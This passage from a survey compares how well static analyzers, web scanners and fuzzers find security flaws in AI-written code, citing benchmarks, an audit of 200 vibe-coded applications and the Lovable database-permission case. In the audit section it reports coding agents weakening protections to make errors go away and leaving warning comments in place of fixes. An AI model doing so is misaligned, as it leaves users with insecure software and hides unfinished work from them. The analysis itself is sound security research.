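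| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.6% | 80.0% | 69.6% | 60.0% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0% | 81.0% | 71.1% | 61.2% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 47.6% |

The analyzers' recall on code by the same DeepSeek model ranges from 4.2% to 93.8% across benchmarks. The language and the analyzers are the same, so the difference has to come from the tasks and from what each benchmark counts as insecure.

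The arithmetic behind this is simple. A tool's overall recall is the average of its recall on each class of flaw, weighted by how common the class is in the test:

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

where *w*₁ is the first class's share of all the flaws and *r*₁ the tool's recall on that class. Take an invented tool that finds 80% of injection flaws and no missing access checks. On a benchmark with nine injection flaws for every missing check, its recall is 72%. With the proportions reversed, it is 8%. Whoever selects the tasks sets the weights.

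RiskyPy's design favors the analyzers because it includes a task only if Bandit or Semgrep flagged a strong model's solution to it. High recall on RiskyPy therefore shows mainly that other models make the same recognizable mistakes on those tasks. In SecEvalPlus, by contrast, many flaws have no pattern in the source code that a rule could match, according to Lunghi and colleagues. Neither set is a sample of what developers ask models to write, so neither recall figure estimates the analyzers' recall in ordinary work.

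High precision can also reflect a high base rate of vulnerable programs. The highest precision, 83.3% on SecEvalPlus, is slightly below the base rate of 87.3% and comes from only six flagged programs. On RiskyPy, the analyzers reached their high recall by flagging nearly everything, including 70% to 86% of the secure programs.

OWASP's Benchmark scores tools by recall minus the false alarm rate, which is a steadier measure. In the table, this score never exceeds about 11 percentage points, and it is negative in three of the eight rows. In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, it was about 22 points for Semgrep and 23 for CodeQL.

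Even the 32.4% recall on DeepSeek's BaxBench applications probably overstates how much the tools detect. An exploitable application counts as detected if it triggers any alert, including a common one about the network addresses it accepts connections on. An application with an exploitable login page therefore counts as detected even if its only alert is the one about network addresses, which is unrelated to the flaw.

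The verdicts on RiskyPy are uncertain. When two software engineering experts labeled the same 50 programs, they agreed on only 33, mostly because one was stricter than the other. The judging model's labels matched each expert's somewhat more often than the experts' labels matched each other. The experts had to decide whether an attacker could exploit anything in a program, which leaves much more to opinion than the easier question Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers had, whether a program contained one named class of flaw.

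A few rules produce most of the static analysis findings in AI-written code. In experiments where Semgrep checked programs while models were writing them, only 11 of its 225 rules ever interrupted a model, and only six interrupted any one model ten or more times. Bandit adds little because it also has rules for the dominant patterns: evaluating text as code, loading serialized objects, running shell commands and parsing XML.

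### Analyzers that disagree

Researchers without labels can still run several analyzers on the same code and compare the results. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) did this for C and C++ in *LLM-CSEC*. They wrote 84 prompts based on MITRE's catalogue entries for the two languages and gave them to ten models, all now old or small, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered once as a general assistant and once with an instruction describing it as good at writing secure code.

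CodeQL reported 38 classes of flaw in the resulting programs. Snyk Code, a commercial analyzer, reported 13. CodeShield, which Meta built to filter insecure code generated by language models, reported three, and no class appeared in all three tools' results.

Part of this disagreement is only in the numbering. All three tools found buffer overflows, but CodeQL labeled most of them CWE-120, CWE-787 and CWE-805, Snyk Code used CWE-122, and CodeShield used CWE-119. CodeQL's list also has more entries than distinct problems. CWE-252 and CWE-253 both cover mistakes in checking a function's return value, and their counts are almost identical for every model, presumably because one query carries both numbers. Shahid and colleagues count three classes that CodeQL and Snyk Code share, but their tables contain a fourth, a form of path traversal listed as CWE-023 in one and CWE-23 in the other.

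The rest of the disagreement between the analyzers is real. With the general instruction, CodeQL reported a flaw in 34% of Gemini's files, the highest share of any model, but Snyk Code reported nothing in Gemini's code under either instruction. Snyk Code found the most classes of flaw in Llama 2's code, whereas CodeQL found the most in Mistral's. A developer choosing a model by its scan results could reach opposite conclusions depending on the analyzer.

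CodeQL also had to compile these programs before analyzing them, and it skipped those that did not compile. Gemini, Llama 2 and CodeLlama produced the most such files. A model's flaw count can therefore be lower because its code is broken, much as happened with Qwen and Semgrep in the study of rewritten C functions.

*PurpCode* (2025) reports a similar contrast between CodeQL and Amazon's CodeGuru. Of the 25 classes on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, CodeGuru reported 11 in AI-written code and CodeQL reported four. Some of the extra classes could be false alarms, but results from a single analyzer still partly reflect that analyzer's rules.

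### Classes that CodeQL left empty

CodeQL is a common choice for judging AI-written code, so the classes of flaw in which it finds nothing matter more than they would for most other tools. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) ran it on 567 Python programs that seven AI tools had written in response to 81 prompts. The prompts targeted 12 classes of flaw, and CodeQL found no instances of six of them.

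The CodeQL queries did not cover three of the six classes. Judging by where Morkonda and colleagues took their severity ratings, these were missing authentication, poorly protected credentials and unrestricted file uploads. CodeQL has queries for the other three (SQL injection, unsafe loading of serialized objects and wrong file permissions), but they returned nothing.

CodeQL found no SQL injection, which is surprising because its check for that flaw is well established. The models may have mostly written parameterized queries, as they did in Veracode's tests, or some programs may have been fragments in which CodeQL recognized no source of untrusted input.

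Morkonda and colleagues filled the gap by asking GPT-4o to look for the six classes. It reported 436 cases, including 210 of poorly protected credentials, 130 of unrestricted uploads and 51 of SQL injection. These can't all be counted as flaws that CodeQL missed, because the researchers checked the cases by hand but did not build an independent set of labels, and GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools that had written the code. Their discussion of SQL injection mentions programs that already passed user input as a parameter, so some of those 51 cases may be false alarms. The study does show, more narrowly, that someone who scanned these programs only with CodeQL would have seen zeros for half the targeted classes, and could not have told whether each zero meant that the code was secure or that CodeQL had no query for that class.

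CodeQL was useful for mistakes that have a fixed, recognizable form. It found 559 flaws in the other six classes, and about 263 of those, nearly half, were web applications running in debug mode, which can expose an interactive console to outsiders. Another 82 were passwords or keys in the source code, and 66 were cases of path traversal.

### How analyzers do on human code

Analyzers also miss most flaws in code that people wrote. In 2023, before most of the studies of AI-written code, Li and colleagues tested seven Java analyzers. Combined, they missed 70.9% of the vulnerabilities, according to *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026). In 2024, Charoenwet and colleagues studied analyzers as an aid to code review and found that they could detect certain vulnerabilities but struggled with those that depend on context, as summarized in *SecureReviewer* (2025).

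Tang and colleagues' own study is much larger and more recent. They collected 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code from 1,116 open-source projects, 2,000 from each year from 2016 to 2025. Half contained a known vulnerability and half were fixed versions. Most of the code dates from before AI coding tools were common, although some of the later code may be AI-written. The researchers tested three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer (an open-source analyzer from Meta) and one of Semgrep.

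| Analyzer | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% | 48.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% | 50.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% | 49.2% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% | 48.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% | 66.5% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% | 48.8% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% | 49.2% |

Except for the 2024 release of Infer, the tools flagged fixed code about as often as vulnerable code. CodeQL's recall nearly tripled in five years, but its false alarm rate rose just as much, so the newer release raises more alerts without distinguishing vulnerable code from fixed code any better.

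This test is severe because a fixed file is usually almost the same as the vulnerable one, and any alert about something else in the file appears both before and after the repair. For example, in a 2023 case from HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, CodeQL's 2024 release warned about a possible overflow in both versions, because the repair handled an empty header and didn't change the suspicious line. The two alerts count as one hit and one false alarm, though neither concerns the vulnerability. The method also counts alerts about other real flaws as errors when they appear in fixed code, though a developer who scans a whole project gets some value from them.

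The recall figures in the table are still generous, because any alert in a vulnerable file that the repair changed counts as a detection. Tang and colleagues examined cases where a tool's score had fallen sharply between two years and found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts were on a line the repair had changed. The share may be higher outside these extreme cases, but the true recall is probably well below the published figures.

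Results for other languages are no better. In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, a 2026 study of 320 known vulnerabilities, five of the tools missed between 94.1% and 99.7%. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested the free edition of Semgrep on only four WordPress plugins. Semgrep raised 19 alerts but identified none of the known vulnerabilities, though better rules might have found some.

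*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) provides the closest human-written counterpart to GPT-4o's Python programs. Pellew and Raza labeled 676 vulnerabilities by hand in 26 Python applications that people had made insecure on purpose for teaching and security competitions. They also labeled 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. Semgrep had 17.5% recall and 20.5% precision, and Snyk Code had 16.7% recall and 28.2% precision. SonarQube, another widely used analyzer, had only 6.5% recall but 61.1% precision. Pellew and Raza sell a competing scanner, which gives them a reason to make these tools look weak, but they have published the labels and the scoring code.

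Even on familiar types of flaw, the best reported recall for these rule-based analyzers was only 32% on SQL injection and 24% on command injection.

Pellew and Raza also cite a report by the company Ghost Security, which found that 99.5% of command injection alerts on Python web applications built with Flask were false. If the rate was similar for the functions that Improta and colleagues compared, AI-written Python might have drawn more of these alerts more because of how it calls the operating system than because it has more exploitable flaws. However, their code was not limited to Flask applications, and the tools and rules may have differed.

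### Whether authorship changes the accuracy

Semgrep's recall was 54% on GPT-4o's programs and 17.5% on Pellew and Raza's human-written applications. The two studies measured recall differently and on different kinds of code, so the gap doesn't show that flaws in AI-written code are easier to find. Firouzi and Ghafari compared one verdict per program with one label per program. Pellew and Raza counted a detection only if the alert named the right file, gave an acceptable class of flaw and pointed to within ten lines of the flaw. GPT-4o's programs were answers to small, separate tasks, while the human-written applications had several files, and flaws can be harder to trace across files. Pellew and Raza also labeled missing authentication as a vulnerability even where the teaching application lacked it by design, which puts more weight on a class of flaw that analyzers handle badly.

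Comparing the 4.2% recall on DeepSeek's SecEvalPlus programs with Semgrep's 46.5% on the open-source C and C++ code would suggest the opposite conclusion, but that comparison would be no better.

A fair test would run the same version of an analyzer on human and AI-written code for similar tasks and have reviewers label both by the same standard. A search found no such study. Without one, nobody can say whether static analyzers miss a larger share of the flaws in AI-written code than in human code. The evidence supports the weaker claim that they miss many flaws in both.

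Static analyzers could plausibly catch a larger share of the flaws in AI-written code than in human-written code if models keep to the popular libraries that analyzers cover. They could also catch a smaller share if models leave out more protections than people do.

The missing comparison also limits what alert counts can show about human and AI-written code. Suppose that 8% of human functions and 12% of AI-written functions are flawed, and that an analyzer catches 60% of the flawed functions in the human code but 40% in the AI-written code. With a false alarm rate of 1% for both, it flags about 5.7% of the functions in each group. The two groups look equally safe, although the AI-written code has 50% more flawed functions. Mao and colleagues found nearly equal rates of high-risk alerts in repositories, but their data cannot rule out a difference in the share of flaws caught, in either direction.

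Borrowing error rates from Firouzi and Ghafari does not solve the problem. If a tool's recall is at least as high as its false alarm rate, the share of code it flags is at least equal to the false alarm rate. Semgrep had a false alarm rate of 32% on GPT-4o's programs, and if that rate held in other tests, it would flag at least 32% of the code in each. In the study by Improta and colleagues, however, it flagged at most about 8% of any author's Python functions. Its false alarm rate must be far lower on ordinary functions than on tasks that researchers chose to provoke flaws. Its recall on ordinary functions could also be lower, or it could be higher, and measuring it would require people to read the functions that Semgrep did not flag.

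## Missing access checks and other absent protections

Static analyzers have least to work with when a flaw consists of something the program does not do. Take the page on which a web shop shows a customer's order. Either of these lines of Python could fetch the order from the database:

```python
order = Order.objects.get(id=order_id)
order = Order.objects.get(id=order_id, customer=request.user)
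```

Neither line allows SQL injection, but the first returns any order to anyone who supplies its number, so one customer can read another's. The second returns an order only to the customer who placed it. The first line would still be correct on a page for warehouse staff, and the same kind of query on a table of products would be correct for all users. To classify the line, an analyzer would need information about who should use the page and whose data the table holds, and programs seldom state either.

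Some missing protections are easier to detect because nearly every application needs them. For example, CodeQL has a rule for missing limits on login attempts. But no general requirement determines who may read an order or approve a refund.

### Eleven handlers without a key

A real case appears in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, by Deng, Fan and Meng. The application's server had a set of handlers, which are functions that each answer requests to one address, or route. An AI agent later added a group of new routes, along with a function called `validateApiKey` that rejects requests without a key. It applied the function to the new routes only, and 11 older handlers stayed open to anyone. Shortened, the code looks like this:

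```js
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router)   // new routes: key required
app.post('/extract-frames-scene', handler)     // older route: no key
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler)       // older route: no key
```

The last two lines define a route in the ordinary way, so a pattern rule has nothing to match. The project's owner could write a rule that flags every route without `validateApiKey`, but a vendor could not ship that rule because other projects name their checks differently. A general rule against routes with no visible check would also flag sign-up pages, contact forms and any handler that performs its check internally.

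Taint analysis would probably not find the flaw either. Judging by its name, one of the open handlers transcribes speech, so it is supposed to process whatever a visitor sends, but strangers can use it at the owner's expense. If a handler does pass input to a database, a parameterized query prevents injection, and the analyzer raises no alert. A different rule could treat every database read as a sink and every permission check as the step that makes the path safe, but it would also flag the shop's public product catalogue.

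Comparing similar routes is more promising, because the application's other routes serve as the standard. In the example, a tool that listed each route with its checks would show that some require a key and 11 do not. However, the guarded routes may be the minority, so a tool that treats the majority as normal could miss the flaw. Deng and colleagues also describe cases in which an agent adds a new route without a protection that the rest of the application already has, which makes the open route stand out. If an agent never writes any access checks, all the routes look alike and a comparison finds nothing.

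### An audit of 200 deployed applications

Deng and colleagues wanted applications that AI agents had built almost alone. They searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions, and found 74,800 repositories. Removing projects that were trivial, extremely large or poorly documented left 38,078. They then kept only those in which AI had made the first commit and accounted for at least 90% of both the commits and the lines.

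That left 9,041 vibe-coded applications, with a median of 8,254 lines of code and just over eight days between the first commit and the last. Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public site. The researchers audited 200 of the 984, chosen at random.

Two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every application twice, using two different sets of security instructions. Together they produced 11,150 reports, which came to 2,125 candidate flaws after duplicates were merged. Another agent then checked whether each candidate was exploitable and discarded about 40%. Two authors independently reviewed the remaining 1,287 against the source code and the live site, and accepted 1,186.

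At least one flaw was found in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). About two thirds of the flaws were rated critical or high. The table shows the five largest of the ten OWASP categories.

| Category | Flaws | Share of flaws | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 28.58% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 199 | 16.78% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 14.84% | 51.5% |
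| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 9.44% | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 9.11% | 36.5% |

More than three quarters of the access control flaws were in server code, where an application has to enforce its permissions.

The human review gives some protection against false alarms, but flaws that the agents overlooked never reached it. To estimate how many there were, two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the agents' reports, and they found nothing new. Deng and colleagues conclude that the miss rate is below 15%. They use the rule of three, by which an event that never occurs in *n* independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/*n*. But *n* here is 20 applications, so the bound applies to the share of applications in which such a review would find something new, not to the share of flaws that the agents missed. Claude Code also audited applications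 that it had written itself, and it might overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes.

Broken access control affects 64% of the vibe-coded applications and 3.74% of applications in OWASP's data. Deng and colleagues report both figures but warn against comparing them directly, because the datasets differ in scope and in how people found the flaws. The detection method could explain much of the gap. If many of OWASP's contributors relied on automated tools that cannot recognize a missing access check, 3.74% is far too low. The order of the categories is slightly more informative. Injection ranks second among the vibe-coded applications and fifth by the same measure in OWASP's data, and authentication failures rank third and eighth, respectively.

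### Eight ways the flaws arose

For each flaw, two of the authors read the code, its commit history and the surrounding comments, then described how the flaw arose. Their descriptions fell into eight failure modes. The last column of the table lists traces that a simple rule might check for, judging from the published examples.

| Failure mode | What happened | Flaws | Share | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
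| Hidden security rules | The code omits a protection that nobody had asked for | 658 | 55.5% | None, unless the class of flaw has its own rule |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent chose an unsafe mechanism that was good enough for a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | Comments that mention a demo, fixed keys |
| Incomplete change propagation | The agent added a protection in one place but not in others | 110 | 9.3% | Similar routes with different checks |
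| Function-fix side effects | The agent removed an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% | Login details written into the code |
| User-dependent security | The agent left a safety step to the user, who did not take it | 72 | 6.1% | Secret files or outdated packages in the repository |
| Forgotten obligations | The agent postponed a task and never returned to it | 50 | 4.2% | Unfinished-work comments |
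| Hallucination | The code relies on a technical feature that does not exist | 13 | 1.1% | Calls to functions that a library lacks |
| Insecure instructions | The user's instructions required something unsafe | 9 | 0.8% | The instructions, if the user saved them with the code |

Forgotten obligations leave the most obvious signs in the code. In one deployed application, the login code looks up a user by email address, has a TODO comment in place of password verification, and logs the user in on the next line. A text search for TODO and FIXME in login and permission code would find this without data-flow analysis. The paper rates 90% of the flaws in this group critical or high, so the search may be worthwhile even if most of the comments it finds are harmless.

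Searching for revealing comments would find only a small share of the flaws, however. Forgotten obligations and demo-oriented design together account for 224 flaws, or 19%, and not all of these have such a comment. When Deng and colleagues later had agents repeat some of the original tasks, the agent had recognized the risk in 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, and it often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw.

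A different sort of tool, one that checks each call against the library's actual list of functions, could catch some of the hallucinations even without a security rule for them. It would catch the published example, in which the code calls an encryption function that does not exist in Node.js, the software that runs the JavaScript on the server. The call fails, the error handling hides the failure, and the application keeps storing secrets without effective encryption.

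The largest group, hidden security rules, is the hardest to interpret because it combines missing server-side permission checks that nobody requested with flaws that analyzers have long had rules for. The published example is cross-site scripting, in which the program writes an outside response into a web page without sanitizing it, creating a path from a source to a sink. The group's 55.5% share is therefore not the share of flaws that conventional tools would miss.

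The shares also depend on which evidence survived. The authors could identify an insecure instruction only if it was still in the repository or a comment referred to it. Otherwise, they may have put the flaw under hidden security rules.

### What analyzers found when somebody ran them

Deng and colleagues argue that conventional tools can hardly cope with applications that vary so much in size, language and technology, so they used AI agents. They did not test that claim. One of their two sets of security instructions included conventional static analyzers, but the paper does not report their results separately. The claim is least convincing for the 199 injection flaws, which belong to the category analyzers have the most rules for.

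In *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, Konstantinov and Iarlykanova reported that static analyzers with their built-in rules detected 0% of the flaws in 33 examples. This much-quoted result does not directly measure how well the tools work on AI-written code, because the speakers built the examples themselves as basic security training, using Python and the web framework Flask, and did not present them as AI-written.

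Most of the examples have a check, but it covers the wrong thing. In one, a shop removes duplicates from a list of coupons while checking them, then applies the discounts from the original list, so a single-use coupon can count twice. Others check permission for one object and then act on another. Taint analysis accepts such code because it finds the input, a validation step and the sink in the expected order. It does not test whether the program uses the same value it validated.

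The 0% detection rate also covers only built-in rules and five related kinds of flaw, which the speakers chose. Even if the 33 examples were a random sample of such flaws, the true detection rate could be as high as about 9%, by the rule of three. The slides report detection rates of 80% to 100% on the OWASP Benchmark, which consists of more conventional flaws. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova think analyzers could do better on their examples too, because the concepts of taint analysis are enough to describe every failure.

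The most direct test on AI-written code is Chaddha and Cao's *Inside the benchmark*. Their company, ProjectDiscovery, sells an AI-based security tester. They had Claude Code build a banking application, Codex a patient portal and Cursor an insurance system. Each tool worked from three long prompts that described five user roles and what each role could do. The company's researchers confirmed 74 flaws across the three applications, 21 of them of critical or high severity.

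Snyk's static analyzer found none of the 74 flaws and raised five false alarms, some of them about passwords in demonstration data. The web scanner Invicti found ten, all of the lowest severity, and ProjectDiscovery's own product found 66. The 74 include only flaws that the tools in the test found, so any flaw they all missed is not counted. ProjectDiscovery has an obvious interest in the result, and the test covered only three applications, but the company has published the code and the findings for others to check.

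Whether code is flawed can depend on intentions that nobody wrote down. At the bank, a branch manager can freeze a customer's account at any branch, because the code never compares the manager's branch with the account's. The code does check that the user is a manager, so a rule that looks for a missing authorization check would not fire. Chaddha and Cao rate this as a high-severity flaw, and a real bank probably would too. But their prompt let managers freeze customer accounts and limited them to their own branch only when managing tellers. Someone who compared the code with the prompt word for word could have concluded that the code was correct.

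Chaddha and Cao suggest that Snyk's count was zero because the patterns static analyzers look for, such as SQL commands built by joining strings, are largely absent from models' output. That may be true of their three applications, but it isn't true in general. The larger audit found 199 injection flaws, and Improta and colleagues counted thousands of command injection alerts in AI-written Python.

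The security company Tenzai ran a similar test with more agents. Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin each built the same three applications, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. The prompts specified the functions and the technology but gave no security guidance, according to the talk summary published by AppSec Day Israel (2026). Tenzai searched the 15 applications with CodeQL, Semgrep, Snyk and two AI agents, one of them its own product, and people verified every finding. The talk summary reports 70 flaws, while SecurityWeek reports 69.

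None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. Tenzai attributes this to built-in protections, such as parameterized queries and web frameworks that make text safe by default. The agents handled simple permissions reasonably well but did much worse with complex ones, even though the prompts described them in detail. Four of the five agents wrote code that let customers place orders for negative amounts, which the prompts had not ruled out. A Tenzai researcher told Holmes and McLaughlin that no agent stood out as the most secure (*Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*).

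Tenzai criticized the agents most harshly for omitting general protections, such as limits on login attempts and the security headers that tell a browser how to treat a page. It said that in almost all cases the agents "didn't even try" to include them. These omissions are among the easier to detect, because nearly every web application needs the same protections. A missing check for negative order quantities is harder to detect, because a rule would first have to establish that a particular number is a quantity of goods. Tenzai pooled the findings from all its tools, so its results don't show what the static analyzers missed.

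### Database permissions in Lovable's applications

The best-known case of missing protection in vibe-coded applications involves a control outside the application's own code. Applications built with Lovable run mostly in the visitor's browser and often fetch their data directly from a database hosted by Supabase. Row-level security, a set of policies in the database that determine which rows each user may read or change, should keep one visitor from reading another's data.

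In March 2025, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit noticed that one Lovable-built site exposed its whole table of users. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate row-level security in 170 of them, or 10.3% (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). The scan covered only home pages, so the real share may have been higher. The exposed data included names, financial information and secret keys for AI services, according to *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025).

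*CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists the case as incorrect authorization. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The dispute was still on record after an update in April 2026.

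An analyzer that reads only the browser code finds the same query whether or not the database has a policy. Supabase's *Advisors* describes checks that inspect the database itself. They report a publicly reachable table with row-level security switched off, or a policy that has no effect because row-level security is off. Another check uses column names, such as `password` or `passport_number`, to flag unprotected tables that may hold sensitive data. These checks can detect a missing protection because nearly every publicly reachable table needs row-level security, whatever the application does.

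Detecting a wrong policy is much harder than detecting a missing one. In April 2025 Lovable introduced a security scan, but Palmer found that it checked only whether a policy existed. Such a scan would pass a policy that let everyone in. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a later case in which an education application built with Lovable had its access check backwards. It gave anonymous visitors full access and blocked logged-in users, exposing 18,697 user records.

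Supabase's documentation recommends a correction that leaves an access flaw in place. In its example, employees should be able to see only the records of people who are both in their own department and below their own grade. The developer writes one policy for the department and another for the grade. Because the database grants access if either policy allows it, employees can also see records that meet only one of the conditions. Supabase has a check that warns about tables with several such policies, and the documentation recommends combining the two into one. This removes the warning, but the combined policy still joins the conditions with "or", so employees can still see those records.

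Some applications are meant to be public, which makes missing access checks harder to measure from outside. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable and similar tools. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Many of the rest may be ordinary websites that their owners wanted people to visit.

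### Whether human code has the same gap

Endor Labs' *SAST for AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out in defense of AI-written code that people also forget access checks, and that analyzers miss those omissions too. It argues that AI-written code is no worse by default, that its flaws are not new, and that the flaws that scans miss never had a recognizable pattern. Endor Labs sells an AI-based analyzer, so it benefits if customers believe rules are not enough.

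The reply is right about detection. In the Black Hat test, the analyzers scored zero on training examples that two security specialists had built. The 11 open handlers would be just as hard for a rule to find if a person had written them.

These tests can't show whether agents leave out protections more often than people do, because Deng and colleagues, Chaddha and Cao, and Tenzai did not have human programmers build comparable applications. Without that baseline, 91% could be unusually high or normal for small web applications that someone built in about a week.

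A tool's recall depends on the mix of flaws in the code, so an old gap in its coverage can matter more when that mix changes. An analyzer that finds 60% of injection flaws but no access control or authentication flaws would have a recall of 17% on the 714 flaws in those three categories of the 200-application audit. If the agents had written no injection flaws, and Tenzai's wrote almost none, the same tool's recall would fall to zero, even without any new kinds of mistake. Better models could therefore make the code safer but a static analyzer less useful.

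The development process also affects whether flaws are caught. Deng and colleagues point out that conventional projects also contain temporary code and forgotten plans, but requirement checks, code review and release procedures give a team several chances to catch them. A person without security training who builds an application with an agent in a week may have only an automated scan. The same would be true of an inexperienced programmer who wrote the application by hand and published it alone.

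## Fuzzers, web scanners and exploit tests

A tool that runs a program can observe behavior that a static analyzer has to infer from the source. If the web shop's order page sends one customer another customer's order, the response contains the evidence. But the tool has to make that request and then recognize that the response is wrong, and conventional tools are much better at the first step than the second.

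### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer produces raw bytes, so somebody has to connect it to the code under test with a small program called a harness. For a function that reads uploaded order files, the harness can be two lines long:

```python
def harness(data):            # the fuzzer supplies the bytes
    read_order_file(data)     # the code under test
```

The fuzzer then repeats four steps, often for hours:

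1. Take a saved input, such as a valid order file, and change part of it at random.
2. Run the harness on the changed input and record which parts of the code it reaches.
3. If it reached code that no earlier input had reached, save it for further changes.
4. If the oracle reports a failure, keep the input as evidence.

The third step, coverage feedback, makes the search far better than random guessing. A random file almost always fails the program's first format check. Once an input passes that check, the fuzzer builds on it until its inputs fit the format well enough to reach rarely executed code, as the training company 8kSec explains. Fuzzers produce few or no false positives, according to *AIJon* (2026), a paper on guiding fuzzers. One reason is that each report includes an input that made the program fail.

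A clean fuzzing run is no evidence about code that the harness never reaches. Google (2024) used AI-written harnesses on open-source projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours, and found 26 new vulnerabilities. One had probably been in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, for two decades. Another was in a function that an existing harness already tested. Fuzzing can miss bugs even in code it reaches, because a line may fail only for certain values.

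### What counts as a failure

Crash detectors suit C and C++ because these languages let a program write outside the memory it has set aside. A program that does this may crash or carry on with corrupted data. Developers therefore compile it with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when it makes an illegal memory access. The checks work regardless of the program's purpose, since no program should make such an access. AI-written C appears to contain many of these errors, judging by the thousands of buffer overflow alerts that Improta and colleagues counted.

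Neither oracle detects the leaked order, because the server runs a valid query and returns a well-formed page. Fuzzers can still find a missing protection if its absence has an effect that the oracle detects. In lean-zip, a library for compressed files, the archive parser passed a size stated in the file to a read operation without validating it. The fuzzer AFL found this denial-of-service flaw, according to a post on kirancodes.me. A missing authorization check has no such effect, so detecting it requires a different oracle.

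| Oracle | What it treats as a failure | A flaw it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crash detector | The program stops unexpectedly | An unhandled error |
| Sanitizer | The program makes an illegal memory access | A buffer overflow |
| Time limit | The program runs too long | Denial of service |
| Comparison | Two programs that should agree give different results | A wrong translation by a compiler |
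| Property | The program breaks a rule that somebody stated | One customer reading another's order |

### Fuzzers on AI-written programs

A search found no study that measured how many known security flaws a fuzzer finds in AI-written programs, or that compared the result with the same measure for human-written code. The available tests measure crashes and wrong results instead.

In an early study, *AutoSafeCoder* (Nunez, Jha and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o wrote Python programs for 121 tasks that cover 69 classes of flaw. One AI agent reviewed the code for vulnerabilities, and another fuzzed it. The fuzzing agent proposed starting inputs, changed them over 150 rounds and used the program's exit code to detect crashes. Five of the 65 programs it processed crashed, and the system repaired all five.

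The system's better-known result is that the share of vulnerable programs fell from 49% to 36%. Both figures come from Bandit, a static analyzer, and reflect the whole system, so the fall can't be credited to the fuzzer. The fuzzer's recall can't be calculated from five crashes in 65 programs either, because nobody established which of the 65 were flawed.

*SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. A model wrote 1,152 Java solutions to 96 algorithm problems, using 12 prompts for each problem. A model then wrote a harness for each solution that kept inputs within the limits stated in the problem. The oracles checked for crashes, timeouts, numbers too large for their type, and different outputs from the same input.

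Half of the solutions, 576 in all, served as the test set. Of these, 336 were buggy, meaning that they failed the problem's official tests, not that an attacker could exploit them. A fuzzer that spent equal time on each program caught 245 of the buggy solutions, a recall of 72.9%. The published accuracy implies that it also flagged about 43 of the 240 sound solutions, or 18%. Six of the 12 prompts pushed the model toward a specific mistake, such as an inefficient algorithm, and those prompts produced about three quarters of the buggy solutions. Several of the induced mistakes were of the types that the oracles detect.

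Some of these failures could matter for security, because an attacker who can make a server run too long can block other users. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reported 434 exploitable flaws in AI-generated applications, and denial of service was among the most common. In the *SAFuzz* experiment, automatically generated unit tests, which compare outputs with expected answers, caught only 48.6% of the buggy solutions. A faster version of the fuzzer had a recall of 67.3% alone and 79.5% when combined with these tests. Yang and colleagues suggest that fuzzing mostly exposes run-time failures and overlooks wrong answers.

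Compiler testing is an example of fuzzing with an oracle, a way to tell when output is wrong. Regehr (2026) tested Claude's C Compiler, an AI-written program that translates C code into a form the computer can run. His research group had built two tools, Csmith and YARPGen, that generate random C programs to test compilers. YARPGen predicts what each program should print. Csmith doesn't, so testers compile each of its programs with two compilers, or two modes of one compiler, and compare the results.

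In earlier results posted on GitHub, the AI-written compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen repeatedly and had OpenAI's Codex fix each bug it found. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 overnight tests with each tool found no more mistranslations. The tools work on AI-written compilers without a new kind of oracle. However, they cover only part of the C language, and the bugs were correctness errors, not known security flaws.

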